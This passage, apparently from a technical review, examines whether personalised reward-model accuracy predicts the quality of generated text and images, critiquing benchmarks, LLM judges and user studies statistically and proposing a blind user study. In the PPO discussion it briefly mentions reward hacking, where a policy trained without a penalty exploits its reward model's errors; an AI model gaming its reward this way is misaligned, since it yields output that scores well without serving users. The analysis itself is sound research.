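| Arts | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The chosen answers are more accurate, relevant and helpful than the rejected ones on every subject, although Ma and colleagues say that the two answers in each pair differ only in how well they suit the user. Fit to the rubric is still by far the largest difference.

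These smaller gaps could explain many correct predictions. Suppose every answer about society got 4 or 5 for helpfulness. The rejected answers' average of 4.30 would then mean that 70% of them got a 4, compared with 3% of the chosen answers. If the two ratings in a pair are independent, someone who always picked the answer rated more helpful, and guessed when they tied, would be right about 83% of the time. If the weaker rejected answers all got a 3 instead, the figure would be about 67%. However, the raters could see the rubric, and may have given an answer a lower helpfulness rating because it didn't meet the rubric.

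An example from the paper shows how a user's own preferences can overlap with what most people would want. A doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests moving towards the topics that interest the student and doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. This student's rubric includes communication with the supervisor, but almost anyone asking this question would want the answer to cover it.

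### What accuracy on these pairs measures

With no information about the user, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the chosen answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. With the rubric in its prompt, that rose to 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that general-purpose models fail to infer.

The higher figure shows that the labels are consistent, but it is weak evidence of how well a model could learn a user's taste. The chosen answer was written to follow the rubric, so a model given the rubric only needs to check which text followed it. The rubric is also specific to a single question. A user's earlier posts may not reveal what they want to know this time, and in that case even a model that interpreted those posts perfectly would score well below 98%.

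Past posts helped less than the rubric did, and putting them directly into a reward model's prompt lowered its accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the question and the past posts, and gave the predicted rubric to the reward models. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it slightly above the level with no profile. They also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices, with and without a description of the user. The description raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average with an 8-billion-parameter language model, but lowered it by 1.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter one.

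Writing style also predicts some of the labels. Simple classifiers given only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, were 61% to 65% accurate. That is well above 50%, though Ma and colleagues take it as evidence that style alone can't reliably separate the answers. Comparing two answers is easier than judging one, so if the classifiers judged answers one at a time and their scores were normally distributed, their accuracy would correspond to 66% to 71% on pairs, about what many of the reward models scored.

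The reward models were not trained on these pairs, so they may not have used the same cues. When another language model reworded all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they probably did not rely on particular phrases. But rewording would not remove a difference in how directly the two texts answer the question.

### Six reward models and the text they produced

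To test whether accuracy predicts the quality of new text, Ma and colleagues used a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For best-of-N, each of six reward models picked one of the policy's 16 answers to every question. For PPO, they trained a separate copy of the policy with each reward model. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then judged how well the resulting answers covered the user's rubric.

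The table gives the average over the three subjects, with each model's rank in brackets. The untrained policy's own answers averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
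| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

The least accurate reward model came second with both methods, close behind the most accurate one. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For best-of-16, the differences are 0, 3, 0, 0, 1 and 4, so Σd² is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO, Σd² is 22 and the correlation is 0.37. Both match the published figures.

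With six models, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, according to a table of critical values from the University of Washington. If accuracy were unrelated to the results, a random ordering would still give a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three and at least 0.37 about one time in four. The approximate 95% intervals run from about −0.7 to 0.9, so accuracy on this benchmark could be anything from a misleading predictor to an excellent one.

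The data are largely inconclusive because leaving out a single model can change the correlations substantially. They are 0.7 for best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO without InternLM2-1.8B, but −0.3 and −0.1 without InternLM2-7B.

#### Precise accuracies, but only six of them

Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject, which gives a margin of about 3 points. But that margin only reflects how precisely they measured each reward model. Even with no measurement error, six models would be too few to show that the correlation holds for reward models in general.

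The order is also uncertain. Three of the six accuracies are within a point of one another. Another table gives different averages for the same reward models on the original answers, such as 62.0% instead of 68.5% for Skywork-V2-8B, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With those averages, the correlation would rise to 0.43 for best-of-16 and stay at 0.37 for PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO scores have no published margins of error.

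#### The comparison with earlier test sets

Accuracy on the two parts of PersonalRewardBench correlated with the same results at 0.03 to 0.14. The new benchmark's advantage depends mostly on one model. If InternLM2-7B and Skywork-V2-8B, which are 2.4 points apart in accuracy, had swapped places, the correlation would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.03 for best-of-16 and from 0.37 to 0.20 for PPO.

Ma and colleagues also report measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, on which their benchmark does much better. Its NDCG, a search-engine measure that gives a perfect ranking 1, was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, while the earlier sets scored 0.66 to 0.70. But with six models, a ranking with the right model first and the other five in reverse order still scores 0.90. The high NDCG therefore shows little more than that the most accurate reward model also gave the best results,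 which would happen by chance one time in six. On rank-biased overlap, another such measure, the benchmark scored 0.57 and the earlier sets 0.37, and the difference of 0.20 is exactly the credit given for putting the right model first.

#### What the results say about personalisation

The six reward models are shared across users and have no information about any of them. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model favours answers that happen to cover more of a rubric. It leaves open whether a reward model that has learned more about a user leads to text that suits that user better.

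The generated answers were also very different from the test pairs. The judge gave the benchmark's chosen answers an average of 0.86 and its rejected answers, which were written to avoid the rubric, an average of 0.39. If the scales are the same, even the best results in the table are below 0.39. A reward model that can pick the better of two fluent Gemini answers may not find the least bad of 16 answers from a tiny policy.

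Length might explain the success of InternLM2-1.8B. A longer answer can cover more of a rubric, so a reward model that simply gave longer answers higher scores could do well at picking answers. This would help little in the benchmark, where both answers have the same 100-word limit. The paper doesn't report how long the generated answers were, so this explanation is a guess.

The PPO scores are also hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes reward hacking more likely. Of the 18 scores, one for each reward model and subject, 7 are lower than the untrained policy's. With Skywork-V2-8B, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 before training. Accuracy varied far less, from 67% to 72%. Such large swings in the scores suggest that training sometimes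 broke down, and a second run might have ranked the reward models differently.

The judge agreed with the human raters about which answer fitted the rubric better in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But the two answers in each pair are opposites by design, so this doesn't show that the judge can rank similar answers from one small policy.

### Can a better measure help?

Larger experiments without personalisation give mixed results. In Malik and colleagues' study of 113 reward models, accuracy predicted best-of-16 results well. But Skywork-V2-8B, the top scorer on their benchmark, came fifth out of six in Ma and colleagues' best-of-16 test. A reward model can be good at finding correct answers without being good at finding the points that one person wanted an answer to cover.

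For reinforcement learning, Shang and colleagues tried changing how they counted errors. They used 13 reward models to train each of four small policies, with another reward model in place of human judgement. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), V)

where V is the policy's average reward on that prompt. If the reward model ranks the pair wrongly but gives both responses less than V, the error does not count, because training makes the rejected response less likely anyway. Although this version usually beat ordinary accuracy, its rank correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments and was sometimes negative.

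*R-Align* (2026) reports a much stronger predictor of reinforcement learning results for reward models that explain their verdicts. On the HelpSteer3 preference pairs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with those results, while a score that also accounted for the quality of the stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with the results. The comparison also included the paper's own models, which were trained to give sound reasons, so much of the 0.95 correlation may reflect the difference between them and the other models. Applying this method to personalised reward models would require users' reasons as well as their choices, but most preference datasets record only the choices.

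### Picking one of 64 responses

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026), by three of the creators of Personalized RewardBench, tests selection on a larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 responses to each prompt in nine datasets, with information about the user in the prompt. The researchers scored each response by its ROUGE-L against a reference text. The possible gain is the difference in score between a single response and the best of the 64, and the researchers measured how much of it different selectors achieved.

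The best of four shared reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters achieved between −5% and 23% of it. On the three LaMP-QA datasets, none did better than a single response.

These questions also appear in Personalized RewardBench, and the reference texts are the benchmark's chosen answers. Both studies included InternLM2-7B, so the table shows its accuracy beside two measures of the text it selected. The last column gives the best result among the four reward models, so InternLM2-7B did no better than this.

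| Subject | Accuracy on pairs | Rubric score, untrained policy → best-of-16 | Share of possible ROUGE-L gain, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 66.0% | 0.12 → 0.19 | −5% |
| Lifestyle | 71.7% | 0.15 → 0.25 | −5% |
| Society | 75.0% | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0% |

The same reward model scored the chosen answer higher in most pairs and picked new answers that covered more of the rubric. Yet the answers it picked were no closer in wording to the chosen answer than a random one. An answer can cover the same points in different words, so the rubric score is probably the more relevant measure. The two experiments also used different policies, and in the later one the reward models were given the user's past questions and tested on only 77 to 108 questions per subject. Still, whether accuracy appears to predict quality depends heavily on how researchers measure quality.

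The paper's own selector is the small ranking model, which is trained to predict ROUGE-L from the policy's internal representations of the prompt, the user's profile and the response. It beat the four shared reward models on all nine datasets. A version with 30 million parameters achieved 12% to 66% of the possible gain, compared with 22% to 70% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to do the same. Both had an advantage because they were trained on the measure used to test them. The ranking model also won on BLEU, but BLEU measures overlap with the same reference.

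The paper reports no pairwise accuracy, but it can be roughly estimated from the share of the possible gain that each selector achieved. If a selector's errors are scattered noise, this share equals the correlation between its scores and true quality. Under the earlier formula for such errors, shares of 12% to 66% correspond to accuracies of about 54% to 73% on pairs of the policy's own responses. The best shared reward model would have reached at most 57%, and about 50% or less on the LaMP-QA questions. By this estimate, InternLM2-7B's accuracy of 66% to 75% on the benchmark's constructed pairs does not predict how well it ranks the policy's own answers by ROUGE-L.

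*Rethinking Personalized Generation* also compares six personalised methods on explanations of why a product or place suits a user, with each method learning from up to eight of the user's earlier interactions. GPO picked the explanations with the highest ROUGE-L averaged over three datasets (21.3), followed by VPL (20.8), PAL (20.4), PReF (19.7), LoRe (19.5) and SynthesizeMe (16.8). LoRe scored lower than VPL here, but was 14 points more accurate in Rezk and colleagues' experiments on Reddit TL;DR. The methods learned from different data in the two studies, so this reversal is only weak evidence against accuracy as a predictor of quality, but it does show that a method's accuracy on one task may not carry over to how well it selects text on another.

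#### Selecting works better than steering

According to the paper, using the ranking model to steer the policy at uncertain tokens works about as well on short texts and LaMP-QA questions as picking the best of two to four responses. But the steered policy took its most probable token at every other step, whereas it wrote the 64 candidates by random sampling. Taking the most probable token could by itself account for the improvement.

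The paper's sensitivity tests support this. When the researchers raised the uncertainty threshold for steering so high that steering could seldom have occurred, average ROUGE-L across the nine datasets rose by 0.04 points out of 100. The ranking model's guidance therefore seems to have contributed almost nothing, much as with reward-guided decoding on Pref-LaMP. Selection made a real difference, with the best-of-64 explanations scoring 26.5 on the Amazon data and the steered ones 20.0.

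### Personal weights for images

Personalisation improves accuracy most clearly for images. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which website visitors chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. Their reward model scores each image on 50 shared dimensions, derived from 512 visual attributes such as art style, colour and mood. Each user has a weight for every dimension, split into a shared part and a personal deviation, as in Eldagla and colleagues' reward basis decomposition.

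The test used 50 held-out pairs from each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices. Personal weights reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a single set shared by everyone. The gain was at least 5.5 percentage points even among users with only 11 to 20 training pairs.

The comparison is fair because both versions use the same kind of image scores and the same training choices. The gain is far larger than Eldagla and colleagues found for text on PRISM and Community Alignment, where personal weights added almost nothing. People's tastes may differ more in images than in text. But the test users also helped to train the shared dimensions, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for new users. If a user judged several pairs for one prompt, those pairs may also have been divided between the training and test sets.

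Bai and colleagues generated images by adjusting the random noise from which the image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, starts. Over 30 steps, they changed the noise in whatever direction raised the user's reward, leaving the generator itself unchanged. GPT-5.5 then compared the result with an ordinary image for the same prompt, using a description of the user's taste that it had written from ten of the user's recorded choices.

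| Method | Accuracy | Win rate against ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Shared weights | 69.5% | not tested |
| Generator fine-tuned on user descriptions | not reported | 58.5% |
| User description added to the prompt | not reported | 55.7% |

Only one method has both figures, so the study can't show whether higher accuracy leads to better images. It does show that a personalised reward model with good accuracy can steer a generator towards images that a judge considers closer to the user's taste. These images were no better in general quality, beating the ordinary images in only 45% to 52% of comparisons on four standard measures of appearance and fit to the prompt.

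An experiment with artificial users shows how a model can predict choices accurately and still be a poor guide for optimising images. Bai and colleagues gave five artificial users known weights on five image measures, then estimated those weights from 100 choices per user. The fitted models predicted about 90% of held-out choices. For one user, however, the fitted weight on PickScore, a measure of what people generally like, was 0.44 instead of 0.22, and the weight on aesthetic quality was 0 instead of 0.11. These errors hardly affect the predictions, because images that do well on one measure often do well on the others. But an optimiser can raise one measure without raising the others, and it would then give PickScore twice the weight this user wants and aesthetic quality none.

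For the real users, the most informative test not yet run is to guide the generator with the shared weights or with another user's weights. If the win rate stayed near 63%, the 7.6 points of accuracy that the personal weights add would not have improved the images.

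## Judging whether the generated text suits the user

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 judged the personalised images in place of the users. Much of the evidence on personalised text also relies on a substitute for the user. The table compares the usual judges.

| Judge | What it measures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that guided the text | Whether guidance raised its own score | Almost nothing | Its own errors, which guidance tends to exploit |
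| A language model with a profile or rubric | Whether the text fits a description of the user | A few model calls per pair | Whatever the description leaves out |
| Similarity to the user's own writing | Overlap with one text the user wrote | Almost nothing, once that text exists | Good text in other words |
| The user | Which text the user prefers | Time and money, again for every new method | Mistakes the user doesn't notice |

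As the Pref-LaMP titles showed, a reward model's verdict on its own output is useful only for checking that guidance had some effect.

Similarity to the user's own writing is a suitable measure for tasks such as titles and emails, which she would otherwise write herself. The user who asked why the sky is blue has no answer of her own to compare with the generated one. Even if she had written one, it would show how she writes, which may differ from what she likes to read.

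Asking users is affordable on a small scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of personal memories in chatbots, paid participants $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. It collected 821 usable judgements from 87 people, so each judgement cost roughly 75 cents, not counting platform fees or payments to people whose answers the researchers excluded.

### Why another person cannot stand in for the user

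Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish first-person evaluation, by the person the text is for, from third-person evaluation, by someone who knows that person only from a description. They tested third-person judges on OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Crowd workers read a respondent's profile and guessed which of two answers that person had given. The majority vote of three workers was right in 63.3% of 300 cases, and GPT-4, given the same profiles, was right in 62.3%.

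With margins of error of about 5.5 points, the accuracies of people and GPT-4 are indistinguishable, and both are much closer to guessing than to certainty. Since both did equally well with the profile, it is probably the main obstacle. Dong, Hu and Collier point out that knowing someone is a doctor is little help in predicting which drinks they like.

Strangers also disagree with one another about personalised text. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts and preferences from real people's ChatGPT conversations. Five language models then answered new prompts with and without the relevant facts, and three hired annotators compared the answers on a five-point scale. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer the same as or worse than the generic one.

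The ratings of any two annotators had a rank correlation of only 0.325. Part of the disagreement may come from the annotators' own tastes, and no user could settle it, because the researchers took the prompts from a separate dataset and the people whose conversations supplied the facts had never asked those questions. Zhang, Liu and August write that, ideally, the person receiving the personalised answer should judge it.

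A third person can reliably judge some narrower questions. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes pairs of situations, one in which a stated preference should affect the answer and one in which it should not. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version she can afford it, and in the other her wristband has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Two annotators agreed on whether the preference applied in 99.25% of their judgements on 200 sampled pairs, because the text stated both the preference and the constraint. They were not judging whether the user would enjoy the resulting answer.

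### Language models as personalised judges

In Dong, Hu and Collier's 2024 tests, GPT-4 correctly predicted 72.8% of users' choices on PRISM, 63.5% on OpinionQA and 59.1% on a dataset of people's responses to distressing news articles. But it scored 94.6% on Reddit posts where one option openly reflected something in the profile.

The PRISM result provides little evidence about personalisation. GPT-4 got 72.7% of all pairs right with the full profile, and the same percentage with only the profile's least important item. It was apparently predicting which answer most people would prefer. On OpinionQA the full profile did help: accuracy was 63.4% with it and 58.8% with only the least important item.

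Dong, Hu and Collier proposed using only the judge's confident verdicts. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, about 90% of its verdicts on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA were correct. But only 120 of 991 PRISM pairs and 480 of 3,015 OpinionQA pairs met that threshold. On PRISM, 88% of GPT-4's confident verdicts were also correct when it was given only the least important profile item, so its confidence probably identified pairs in which one answer was better for almost anyone.

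A later approach gives the judge explicit criteria. *PREF* (2025), which is unrelated to the PReF method, starts with a general guideline for a good answer and adapts it to the user's profile. A language model then scores answers against the adapted guideline. With all four models tested, this worked better than reminding the model to consider the user's preference. The test used multiple-choice questions from PrefEval, a synthetic benchmark, so although it shows that a guideline helps a judge apply a preference, it doesn't show whether real users would agree with the scores.

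By 2026, language models agreed with one another more than with people on which facts about a user should affect an answer. Zhang, Liu and August asked five recent models and three human annotators to identify these facts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people and 0.30 between a model and a person. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. A panel of language models can therefore agree on a verdict that people would reject.

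The models also rated personalised answers more highly than the annotators did. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators' ratings hardly depended on such mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers with them 0.39 points lower on the five-point scale. Across the five models, those that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more when judging. A laboratory that uses the same model to write and judge answers could therefore mistake the model's habit of mentioning these facts for successful personalisation.

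The best language-model judge had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings. That sounds low, but another person might not have done much better. If the human rating is the average of three annotators whose ratings correlate at r = 0.325, a fourth annotator's expected correlation with it is

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3) ≈ 0.44

The best judge was thus not far from an ordinary stranger. Reward models that the researchers trained on the annotators' ratings reached about 0.3.

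#### Picking a suitable answer and writing one

PairPref also tests the same models as judges and as writers. In one test, eight models chose among four replies in each pair of situations. They succeeded in both situations in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for random choices. When they wrote the replies themselves, both replies were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues warn that the two ranges are not directly comparable, because the scoring rules differ and another language model scored the written answers. But when a model had chosen correctly both times in a pair, it followed the preference in both of its written answers in 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the cheap coffee when credit was short, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. The situations are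 synthetic, but they show that a model can recognise a suitable answer but fail to write one.

### Users judging answers that draw on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants to judge answers personalised with their own information. They ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent queries, and added events from the past month. For each query, the system retrieved nine memories from this information. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without, and the participant chose between them without being shown which was which.

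The conservative prompt allowed the model to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, and the ordinary prompt allowed it when they were relevant and appropriate. The aggressive prompt encouraged the model to use them whenever possible.

| Prompt | About the same | Preferred version without memories | Preferred memory version | Memory version's share, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
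| Conservative | 16.1% | 40.6% | 43.3% | 52% |
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 48% |
| Aggressive | 16.2% | 49.3% | 34.6% | 41% |

The paper gives no margins of error. If each prompt accounted for a third of the judgements, the margins on the last column would be about 6.5 points, or somewhat wider because each participant judged several pairs. The conservative and ordinary results are therefore compatible with no preference either way, but participants probably did dislike aggressive personalisation.

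One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memories, it was unclear what "them" meant, so the answer included a request for clarification. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memories, which used a note about a Spider-Man trilogy to suggest one film per night. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memories suggested noon, when this person was most productive according to the profile, but the participant much preferred the answer without memories.

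The model that wrote the answers may also matter. Under the ordinary prompt, participants preferred the memory version more often with GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%) and Claude (48.1% against 36.5%), but less often with Gemini (30.7% against 59.5%). No weighted average of these three results gives the overall figures for the ordinary prompt, so the per-model and overall figures must come from different sets of comparisons.

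#### How well other judges predicted the users' choices

The researchers tested automatic judges on the 291 pairs in which the participant found one answer much better.

| Judge | Accuracy | Picked memory version |
|---|---|---|
| Always "without memories" | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with a rubric | 59.6% | not reported |
| Skywork-V2-8B, shown the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% |
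| Skywork-V2-8B, not shown the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% |
| Model trained on users' choices | 72.8% | not reported |

Participants picked the memory version in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2 picked it far more often, and in about three-quarters of its errors it chose the memory version when the participant had preferred the one without memories. Giving it a rubric that discouraged forced use of memories brought its accuracy to 59.6%, still within the margin of error of the accuracy it would get by always picking the version without memories.

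GPT-5.2's confidence barely distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones, averaging 76.6 out of 100 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong. On the 226 pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, its accuracy was 60.2%. The confidence filter from 2024 would therefore have done little to improve accuracy here.

The trained model combines 12 features of each pair, such as length, headings and whether the memories justify the answer's assumptions about the user. It learned each feature's weight from other participants' choices. It is given the test user's memories but none of their choices, so its 72.8% accuracy reflects how people in general want a chatbot to use memories. Features unrelated to memory reached 67.0% accuracy on their own, and more headings and greater length had the largest weights.

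Some of this accuracy may come from recognising which model wrote the answers. A rule that picked the memory version for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the other version for Gemini, would have been right in 64.3% of the 291 pairs. That rule was chosen with hindsight, and the trained model wasn't told which model wrote the answers, but headings and length may partly reveal it. The trained model's clearest advantage was on GPT-5.2's answers, where it was right in 66.0% of pairs, while always picking the same version would have been right in at most 51.8%.

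These results come from unusual pairs, because a language model screened 100 pairs for each participant and kept the 15 in which memories made the largest difference. In everyday use, memories may often change the answers very little. Participants also read in the instructions that the answers differed in how they used memory, which may have drawn attention to personal references. The trained model has not yet been used to guide new text, so it is unknown whether its higher accuracy would lead to answers that users prefer.

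### Studies in which people preferred personalised text

Other studies report much higher win rates for personalised text. The table includes the memory study for comparison.

| Study | Who judged | Compared with | Personalised version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ordinary prompt | Users, on their own queries | Same model without memories | 38.7% (other version 41.9%) |
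| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 users | GPT-4o | 67% |
| FSPO | 50 users | Untrained starting model | 68.2% |
| FSPO | 50 users | Model fine-tuned on varied answers | 72.3% |
| UserAlign, food | 120 people using their own taste | GPT-4o's default answer | 85.8% |
| UserAlign, food | 120 people playing a persona | GPT-4o's default answer | 89.2% |
| Proactive assistant | 34 people, replies fitted to others | Non-personalised assistant | 62% |

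#### UserAlign and participants playing a persona

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that generates a pool of 20 answers to one question, asks the user to compare pairs from the pool, and uses the choices to pick a final answer. The experiment divided 960 participants equally between text and images, between UserAlign and a simpler method, and between using their own taste and playing a persona. After ten comparisons, participants using their own taste preferred UserAlign's final answer about food to GPT-4o's default one 85.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a random answer from the pool.

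This is a test of choosing among known answers. The final answer responds to the question the participant has just been working on, and may be one they have already picked several times. Keeping the winner of each comparison and testing it against a new answer would identify the best of 11 answers after ten comparisons. If the default answer were typical of the pool and the participant's choices were consistent, that winner would beat the default 11 times out of 12, or 92% of the time. UserAlign could therefore have achieved its result without learning anything that would help with another question.

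Participants playing a persona read a short description of a person, such as a 36-year-old who grew up with classic adventure games, and chose as that person would. Their win rate after the full number of comparisons was 3.4 points higher for food and 7.6 points higher for images, but both differences are within the margin of error. A small advantage would not be surprising, because a written persona gives everyone a clear, stable criterion.

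Role-play can show whether a method finds suitable text for a taste that someone can put into words. It also lets several people judge text for the same taste, which is impossible with real users. But someone playing a persona is still judging on someone else's behalf. Real tastes may be vaguer, change with the situation or include things the user has never put into words.

#### A reply fitted to somebody else

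Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tested an assistant that offers help without being asked. Each of 34 participants read ten everyday scenarios, each with two replies, and chose the reply that felt more appropriate. They picked the personalised reply 62% of the time. But the assistant had adapted these replies to synthetic personas that the participants knew nothing about. The result suggests the personalised replies were better timed or more tactful in general, but it cannot show that they suited the person judging them.

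In a second part, the same participants rated an assistant over ten interactions. Some used a version that adapted to their feedback, some used a fixed version, and some used a mixture. The adaptive version received higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. Here people did judge an assistant that was adapting to them, but each group had only about 11 people, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

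#### New questions, judged by the users themselves

Shenfeld and colleagues' study and *FSPO* (2025) come closest to testing whether a model has learned something about the user that improves new text. FSPO trains a language model to use a few of the user's past choices, included in its prompt, when it answers. In its human study, 50 participants first chose between pairs of answers, then judged new answers to 11 other questions. In 68.2% of comparisons, they preferred FSPO's answer to the starting model's.

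Both studies had found higher win rates with automatic judges. With simulated users, FSPO beat its starting model 82.6% of the time. With a language-model judge, Shenfeld and colleagues' method won 80.2% of comparisons on PRISM after ten choices per user, but it won only 67% with real volunteers. The questions and users differed, and the PRISM test also used a weaker starting model, so the gaps don't measure the judges' error exactly. But they suggest that a win rate from simulated users is a poor estimate of the win rate with people.

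The choice of baseline makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from personalisation, because FSPO's training could have improved its answers for everyone. In the automatic test, a model trained on the preference data with IPO, a method related to direct preference optimization, already beat the starting model 72.4% of the time, apparently without any information about the user. The human study did not include that model. Neither study showed participants an answer personalised for someone else, which would have revealed whether it mattered whose choices the model had learned from.

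These results may differ from the memory study's partly because the methods used different kinds of information. FSPO, UserAlign and Shenfeld and colleagues' method learn from choices between answers, which directly show what sort of answer a person likes, whereas a memory that someone plays football games in the evening does not. But the memory study also had a stronger baseline, because the same capable model wrote both answers, so we cannot tell from these studies which difference matters more.

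#### Differences between users

Shenfeld and colleagues' interval, from 57.4% to 76.6%, is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give. If the interval allows for repeated choices by the same person, the correlation ρ between two choices by one user follows from the earlier formula for clustered data:

1 + (15 − 1) · ρ = (9.6 / 4.5)², so ρ ≈ 0.25

This large correlation implies that users' individual win rates have a standard deviation of about 24 points around the average of 67%. If these rates are roughly normally distributed, about one user in four would prefer the ordinary answers more often than the personalised ones.

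With the same correlation, FSPO's 68.2% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, assuming all 50 participants judged all 11 questions. The paper reports ±1.93. The 62% in the proactive assistant study would have a margin of about 9 points.

### A small blind user study

The next design tests whether personalisation improves new text for its intended user. It compares text chosen using that user's preferences with text from a shared model and text chosen using another user's preferences.

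1. Recruit 60 people. Each supplies 20 questions they have really asked a chatbot, and chooses between two answers to each of 15 other questions. The personalised reward model learns from these 15 choices.
2. Have one policy write 16 answers to each of the 20 questions, with no information about the user. The personalised reward model picks one of the 16.
3. For ten of the questions, a shared reward model picks the competing answer from the same 16. For the other ten, the personalised reward model picks it using the choices of another participant with similar interests.
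4. Show the two answers in random order, without labels, and say only that they come from a chatbot. Participants can answer "about the same", which counts as half a win. If both picks are the same answer, record a tie without asking.
5. Calculate each participant's win rate separately for the two comparisons, then average over participants. Resample participants to obtain the confidence intervals.

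All the answers come from the same policy with the same settings, so any difference must come from the selection. Keeping every question, even when the two answers are similar, shows how much personalisation would matter in ordinary use. If the user's choices beat the shared model's but do no better than another participant's, the gain is probably not specific to that user.

For n users with k pairs each and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

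0.98 · √((1 + (k − 1) · ρ) / (n · k))

The table uses ρ = 0.25, as estimated from Shenfeld and colleagues' study.

| Users | 5 pairs each | 10 pairs each | 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±11.3 points | ±10.2 points | ±9.6 points |
| 60 | ±8.0 points | ±7.2 points | ±6.8 points |
| 100 | ±6.2 points | ±5.6 points | ±5.3 points |

With 60 users and ten pairs each, both comparisons have a margin of about 7.2 points, so a result of 60% would have an interval from roughly 53% to 67%. If ρ were 0.1, the margin would shrink to 5.5 points. Recruiting more users narrows the margin far more than adding pairs per user, but each new user must also make the 15 choices that the model learns from.

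Each participant makes at most 35 choices. At about a minute per choice, plus ten minutes to collect the questions, the task takes 45 minutes. At the memory study's rate of $14 an hour, paying all 60 participants would cost about $630 before platform fees.

If users truly preferred the personalised text 60% of the time, the study would have about a 78% chance of detecting it. If the true rate were 55%, the chance would be only 27%, and the study would need about 255 users to raise that chance to 80%.
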